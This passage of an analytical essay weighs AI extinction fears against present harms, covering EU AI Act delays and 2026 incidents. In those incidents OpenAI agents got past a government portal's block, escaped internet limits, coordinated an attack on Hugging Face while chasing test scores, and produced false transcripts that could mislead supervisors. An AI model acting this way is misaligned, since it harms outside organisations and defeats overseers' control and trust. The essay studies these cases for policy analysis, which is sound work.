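Neither edition of the report settles what the Code should contain, because the report sorts risks by how they arise. It classes cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, so at least three of the Code's four specified risks are not "systemic" in the report's sense either. The critics had better evidence in the 2025 edition's finding that biased outputs and privacy violations were already well-established harms of general-purpose AI.

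### AlgorithmWatch's position

Two months after the experts finished the Code, AlgorithmWatch explained why it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how longtermists set priorities. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that expected-value calculations look neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. But such calculations have no good way to count dignity or justice, so they favour the view that a large enough benefit can outweigh a violation of someone's rights.

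This helps explain how a committee with no longtermists on it might arrive at the Code's compulsory list. Nobody has to defend a rule against helping terrorists make nerve gas, but a rule against discrimination requires the committee to decide which differences between groups are unfair, and people disagree about that.

Loi and colleagues also describe a causal chain that they think longtermists neglect: human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and without cooperation countries cannot deal with existential threats. They consider this route to the collapse of civilisation about as plausible as misaligned AI. They give no estimate for any step, and they concede that showing how far longtermists underrate such chains would take empirical research. The later steps of Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario have the same difficulty.

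Loi and colleagues also claim that longtermist ethics suits companies because it focuses on risks that don't threaten profits. That is true of a vague statement about extinction, but less true of the Code, which may require a company to pay for expensive tests and hold back a finished model. They also think that genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermist calculations dominate. Yet The Future Society, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, signed the 5Rights letter demanding protection for fundamental rights.

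AlgorithmWatch develops tools for assessing an AI system's impact on fundamental rights, with input from the people affected. The supermarket in the hiring example could use such a tool to find the dialect problem before rejecting anyone, although the Act does not require it to.

### What the dates suggest

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Makers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most duties for high-risk systems were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force six days before that date, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

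| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the model's developer in the hiring example for ignoring the risk of a cyberattack. Until December 2027, nobody can fine the software firm under the AI Act for failing to check its tool for bias. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. The postponement gives firms another 16 months to sell hiring tools that may never have to meet the new standards. Equality law and the GDPR still apply, but they mostly help people after they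 have been harmed.

The rules on catastrophic risk kept their original date while the main rules against discrimination were delayed, which at first glance looks like strong evidence for the distraction hypothesis. In 2023, Joanna Bryson suspected that the Statement on AI Risk was meant to slow or misdirect the AI Act.

The European Parliament and Council say they delayed the rules because technical standards for high-risk systems were late, countries had been slow to set up the bodies responsible for checking these systems, and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. None of these reasons concerns extinction. Missing standards make it hard for a firm to prove that its data are good enough, though lawmakers could have dealt with this through a shorter delay or interim guidance. Parliament and Council also say they did not want to reduce protection. The eventual rules may protect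 people as well as planned, but people who apply for jobs before December 2027 will not benefit from them.

Even before the Omnibus, the Act scheduled the duties for general-purpose models to start a year before those for hiring tools. The Act began with present harms. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, notes that the first draft did not cover general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after generative AI spread, and kept the rules on hiring and credit.

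The drafters shortened the Code's compulsory list at the expense of both communities, and members of parliament complained of weaker risk assessment in general. If fear of extinction had displaced concern about discrimination, one would expect lawmakers to have tightened the rules on catastrophic risk while relaxing the others. The Omnibus also adds a ban on a present harm. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or systems that predictably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards.

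Pressure to reduce the burden on companies explains this pattern better than distraction. Distraction may still have influenced which rules remained, since the drafters borrowed from company frameworks that had focused on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission's use of its new powers will provide further evidence, but by early October 2026 it had held them for only two months, too short a time to judge whether it will pursue a model maker over discrimination as readily as over a missing cybersecurity test.

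## The 2026 dispute over rogue agents and slowing AI development

In 2023, people who feared losing control of AI could point only to arguments and forecasts, but by autumn 2026 they could also point to actual incidents. AI agents at OpenAI had broken into other organisations' computer systems, although nobody had told them to. An agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web and opening files, without asking a person each time. In June, one agent got into an Australian government health portal, and in July, hundreds of others attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

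### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, publishes statistics. The portal blocked its request, but the agent got round the block and opened files that were not public. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

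OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual records. The agent also visited three other government websites, where it looked only at public information.

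It took three months for the news to reach the Australian prime minister's office.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past training and test runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the security weakness | 88 |
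| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Staff at Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, but OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October.

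The incident involved little or no personal data, so in that respect it was at most a very small privacy breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian cases for comparison. They include the health insurer Medibank, where attackers compromised the data of about 9.7 million customers, and the prescription service MediSecure, where a cyberattack exposed the personal and health information of 12.9 million people. The OpenAI incident was minor for patients because of what the portal contained. If the same files had held names and diagnoses, OpenAI's failure to control the agent would have caused a serious privacy breach.

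The same few minutes of agent activity raise questions about both privacy and safety. A data protection lawyer would ask which files the agent opened, whether they concerned identifiable people, and why OpenAI took 83 days to report the incident, while a safety researcher would ask why an agent with a harmless task did not accept a refusal. The incident does not fit well into the old division that put privacy under "near-term" and loss of control under "long-term".

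### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident was much larger. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was testing several models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

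OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days on its premises. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were not genuine and could have misled anyone supervising the agents by reading their records.

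Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. OpenAI staff on call traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the test did not need to stop. The agents later also got into an account on another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

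### Pauses, an essay and an accord

OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August. In September it announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, after an agent in a training run had bypassed limits on its internet access. It then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. The 2023 pause letter had asked every company to stop for six months as a precaution, whereas OpenAI acted alone and after its own agents had already attacked others. It paused in response to security failures, which did not commit it to any view about extinction.

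Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September put extinction back in the headlines. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Calls to slow development followed, including the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei thought AI was beginning to speed up its own improvement across the industry. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

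On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Amodei's steps are aimed at the next generation of models. A slower pace would give people more time to prepare for them, but it would not help an applicant whom an existing hiring tool has wrongly rejected. Outside evaluators and auditors could help with both kinds of harm if they were free to look for discrimination as well as dangerous abilities. They may not help with either if a company can choose what they examine or ignore what they find.

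### Whether the agents or the company went rogue

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it makes an AI model sound like a criminal and takes attention away from the company that built it. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. The operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. In her view, OpenAI "did not have proper security measures in place".

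Ball finds the same problem in the independent report on the incident, which described agents as "recruiters" and "coordinators" working on "R&D projects". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich told him that nobody had similarly described the companies as investigators bound by professional norms and ethics. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors made a related complaint in 2023, that talk of digital minds leads people to blame the machine for its maker's mistakes.

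Mitchell is right about who was responsible, but the off switch is less reassuring than she suggests. The staff on call in June noticed something, looked into it, and let the test continue. An off switch protects people only if whoever controls it recognises the danger, which is harder when hundreds of agents are active and some records are false. The company was negligent, and it also lost control of its agents.

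Ball thinks Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic were both sincere, but that Hubinger's estimate of the risk, over 10%, seems "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI hack. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all Coxon had.

In his Prospect magazine article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball discusses the people who supply the numbers. He says journalists assume that those who make a technology must know best what it will do. He argues that Silicon Valley has encouraged this by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and by presenting technical progress as almost a law of nature. In his view, warning of extinction then flatters the people who do it, since it implies that only a genius could build something so dangerous. He quotes Emily Bender, who regrets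 "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

This is a better argument than the claim that warnings are advertising, because it holds even if everyone is honest. People who train language models are experts in that work, but predicting how a society would respond to a hostile machine, or whether it could recover from an attack, also requires knowledge of politics, armies and public health.

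Ball goes too far, though, in treating fear of extinction as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Many researchers in the AI Impacts survey also thought extinction or permanent disempowerment a serious possibility, and the survey probably under-represents people at the leading companies. Their answers may be poor forecasts, but they suggest that the fear is not confined to those companies. Bostrom was working at a university when he published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

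### The Breakthrough essay against probabilities of doom

A November essay in Breakthrough Journal also rejects "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as extinction. The journal is published by an American environmental think tank that favours new technology. The essay's two writers claim no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones. They recommend approaching AI risk the same way, by examining how a disaster would actually happen and checking the assumptions and arithmetic behind any precise figure.

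The writers think the pathway in the Hugging Face case was fairly ordinary. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and to cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured test environment. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. They didn't need consciousness or a will of their own to do this, and the writers add that software can do terrible damage without either.

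Many people in AI safety would accept most of this account, since they worry that training rewards the wrong behaviour, which then appears in situations developers did not foresee. The writers, however, call "misalignment" incoherent because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys by hacking a website. They add that humanity has no single will for a machine to follow, since almost everyone wants AI not to kill people, yet armies are building autonomous weapons to do so.

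The two examples are consistent once one specifies whose intentions count. A model that helps a customer make a weapon does what the customer intends but not what its developer intends, and an agent that hacks a website may act against the intentions of both. OpenAI acknowledged that its models in Australia "took actions we did not intend", and recognizing this as a failure doesn't require a theory of what humanity wants. The objection has more force against the hope of building a superintelligence that serves everyone's interests, because someone would have to decide what those interests are.

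The writers also argue that every prominent incident happened in a setting designed to test a model's limits. They compare these tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft until something fails, and they see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. Their argument fits the Hugging Face case well but the Medicare case badly. The agent in the Medicare case lacked the usual safeguards, but it was researching public spending and had not been told to test anyone's security. Tests should also not endanger outsiders, and Hugging Face and Services Australia had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

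Their most useful point is that extinction is the wrong standard. They discuss a 2025 RAND study that tried to rule out ways AI might kill everyone. RAND rejected nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are not enough usable warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people could die. It thought AI could plausibly cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. They wonder why a machine that could take over factories to heat the climate couldn't also make more warheads. They conclude that an AI-assisted nuclear war would be unthinkable whether or not anyone survived it.

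A longtermist would still think extinction far worse, because it would prevent future generations from existing. But a longtermist and the Breakthrough writers could support the same controls on AI in nuclear command, or on AI that helps people make pathogens. Their disagreement would matter when they had to divide money between those controls and research on hypothetical superintelligence.

### Gebru on national security

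Timnit Gebru, who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for her criticism of concentrated power in the AI industry, told CNN that treating AI mainly as a matter of national security does not help society, according to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. Talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry with China draws attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies. It can also take decisions about AI out of public debate. Gebru wants citizens to help decide which systems to build, what limits they need and who is responsible for them.

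The first half of this is the distraction argument of 2023. The second half is newer and does not depend on how much attention each subject gets. Governments keep security matters secret and leave them to a few officials. If a government classes AI as a security threat, a benefit claimant may find it harder to learn how an algorithm scored her, even if ministers care about discrimination as much as before.

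Australia's response to the Medicare breach partly supports Gebru's concern. The government commissioned a rapid review and published its 18 recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. But Albanese told reporters about OpenAI's delay in September, and in November, at a senator's request, a minister released correspondence confirming that the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of weak points in government systems would help the next attacker. Gebru's concern is strongest where officials withhold information that would not help an attacker, such as who knew about a breach and when.

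### The present harms that critics name

Critics of extinction warnings still name many of the harms they named in 2023. Bender again said in a BBC article that AI companies were drawing attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to the University of Washington Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Ball lists fraud, sexual images of children, violation of artists' copyright, and deepfakes that undermine democracy. Salon's interview with the writer Cory Doctorow, *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), mentions layoffs, data centres, mass surveillance and war crimes.

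| Harm | Named in 2023 by | Named in 2026 by |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Hanna and Bender | Gebru |
| Exploitation of workers | Bender, Gebru and their co-authors | Bender |
| Taking artists' work | Bender, Gebru and their co-authors | Ball |
| Synthetic media | Bender, Gebru and their co-authors | Ball |
| Power in few hands | Bender, Gebru and their co-authors | Gebru |
| Environmental damage | Mittelstadt and Wachter | Bender |

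The emphasis has moved away from discrimination, which was at the centre of the argument in 2023 but is missing from Ball's list. War was not among the harms that Bender, Gebru and their co-authors listed in 2023. A handful of articles can't show what critics in general think, but the change makes sense, since AI-made fakes and autonomous weapons have become more common while biased scoring systems rarely make news.

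Concern about work has also broadened to cover more people. In 2023 Bender and Gebru wrote mainly about artists and people who label data or filter disturbing material, while Doctorow writes about anyone who works with AI. He calls a person helped by a machine a "centaur" and a person who has to serve the machine a "reverse centaur". His examples of reverse centaurs are the poorly paid, closely monitored workers of Uber and Amazon. Someone who only approves an AI system's decisions is in a similar position, and people worried about gradual disempowerment would recognise the problem.

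The Breakthrough essay also makes a distraction argument, but about a different neglected danger. It argues that talk of misaligned machines takes time from discussing how governments, criminals and armed groups could use AI. In 2023, people who wanted to discuss AI-assisted bioweapons usually belonged to the safety side. The essay instead counts such weapons among the practical problems neglected because of the fear of superintelligence. An activist against biased welfare software might reasonably complain that the essay also draws attention away from her problem.

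Some people who fear extinction from AI have also acted on present harms. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, a harm that critics of extinction warnings now cite themselves. He still ranks extinction as the greater danger. One person's example cannot refute a claim about how newspapers or parliaments divide their attention, but it does show that someone can fear extinction and still take present harms seriously.

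### What the break-ins are evidence of

The two incidents are good evidence that agents can act without authorisation, on a large scale and against organisations unconnected to the test. They also show that a leading company may overlook this for weeks, or notice and misjudge it. Because Hugging Face's systems were real, sceptics can no longer say, as they could before 2026, that such behaviour occurs only in artificial simulations like those in which models blackmailed fictional supervisors.

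The behaviour also resembles what Bostrom predicted in 2012. An agent with a modest goal, such as finding out how much Australia spends on medical care, had a reason to seek access that nobody had given it. The Breakthrough explanation, that training had rewarded cheating, fits the Hugging Face case at least as well. The two explanations are compatible. If careless training is mostly to blame, better training should largely fix the problem. But if almost any capable agent with a goal tends to seek more access, the problem will return in other forms.

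Neither incident involved an attempt to kill anyone or take lasting control of anything. OpenAI found no sign that the agent in Australia had kept its access. The agents at Hugging Face were apparently pursuing a test score. To cause extinction, a system would need to keep working towards a goal for much longer than these agents did, stay hidden or resist once people began to fight it, and have some means of killing billions. Nobody has observed a system that does all of this.

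How far the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how likely they were in any case. Suppose a person put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5% before June 2026. Suppose also that break-ins like these were certain to happen if AI was heading for catastrophe, and had a 50% chance of happening if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the estimate should rise to:

(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 9.5%.

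If the break-ins had a 90% chance of happening anyway, the estimate rises only to about 5.5%. Melanie Mitchell and the Breakthrough writers give reasons to accept the 90% figure, since a company that switches off safeguards and leaves a route to the internet should expect trouble. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot", and possibly the last one we get. That may well be right about the need for better security, and it is a reason to act on such warnings early, but the attack does not demonstrate that AI could kill everyone.

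The incidents should change people's estimates of large but survivable disasters more. An agent that gets into a statistics portal could get into a hospital's records or a bank's, and 700 agents working together could do so in many places at once. Albanese similarly said that the direct implications of the Medicare breach were minor, but that a failure in other areas might be more serious.

### Rules for both kinds of harm

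In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government's AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government intends to bring in legislation in 2027.

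One recommendation the government accepted was to consider a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the harm, or decide whether the agent had intentions. The offence would directly address Ball's complaint about responsibility, and it would apply equally to a leaked medical file and a disabled power grid.

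It is less clear whether the plan would apply to discrimination. A biased hiring tool may be working exactly as its maker designed it, so a regulator looking for security failures could find nothing wrong. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, objected that the plan does not explain where the government will find people who can test advanced models and investigate accidents.

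The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights started from people's rights rather than security. On 14 September it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator to deal with severe risks to human rights. This approach can cover both existential risks and present harms without ranking them, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects life and private life and forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of those rights. A state would fail in its duties if it ignored a serious danger to everyone's life or if it let officials profile claimants by nationality.

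Rights are easier to apply after someone has been harmed than before. The Dutch parents could show a regulator what had happened to them, but nobody can bring a case as a victim of a future extinction. A single regulator would therefore need the power to inspect models in advance, as Amodei's embedded evaluators would, and to act on what it found without the company's consent. It would also have to divide its inspectors between hiring tools and the most advanced models, and it could not work out that division from a list of rights.
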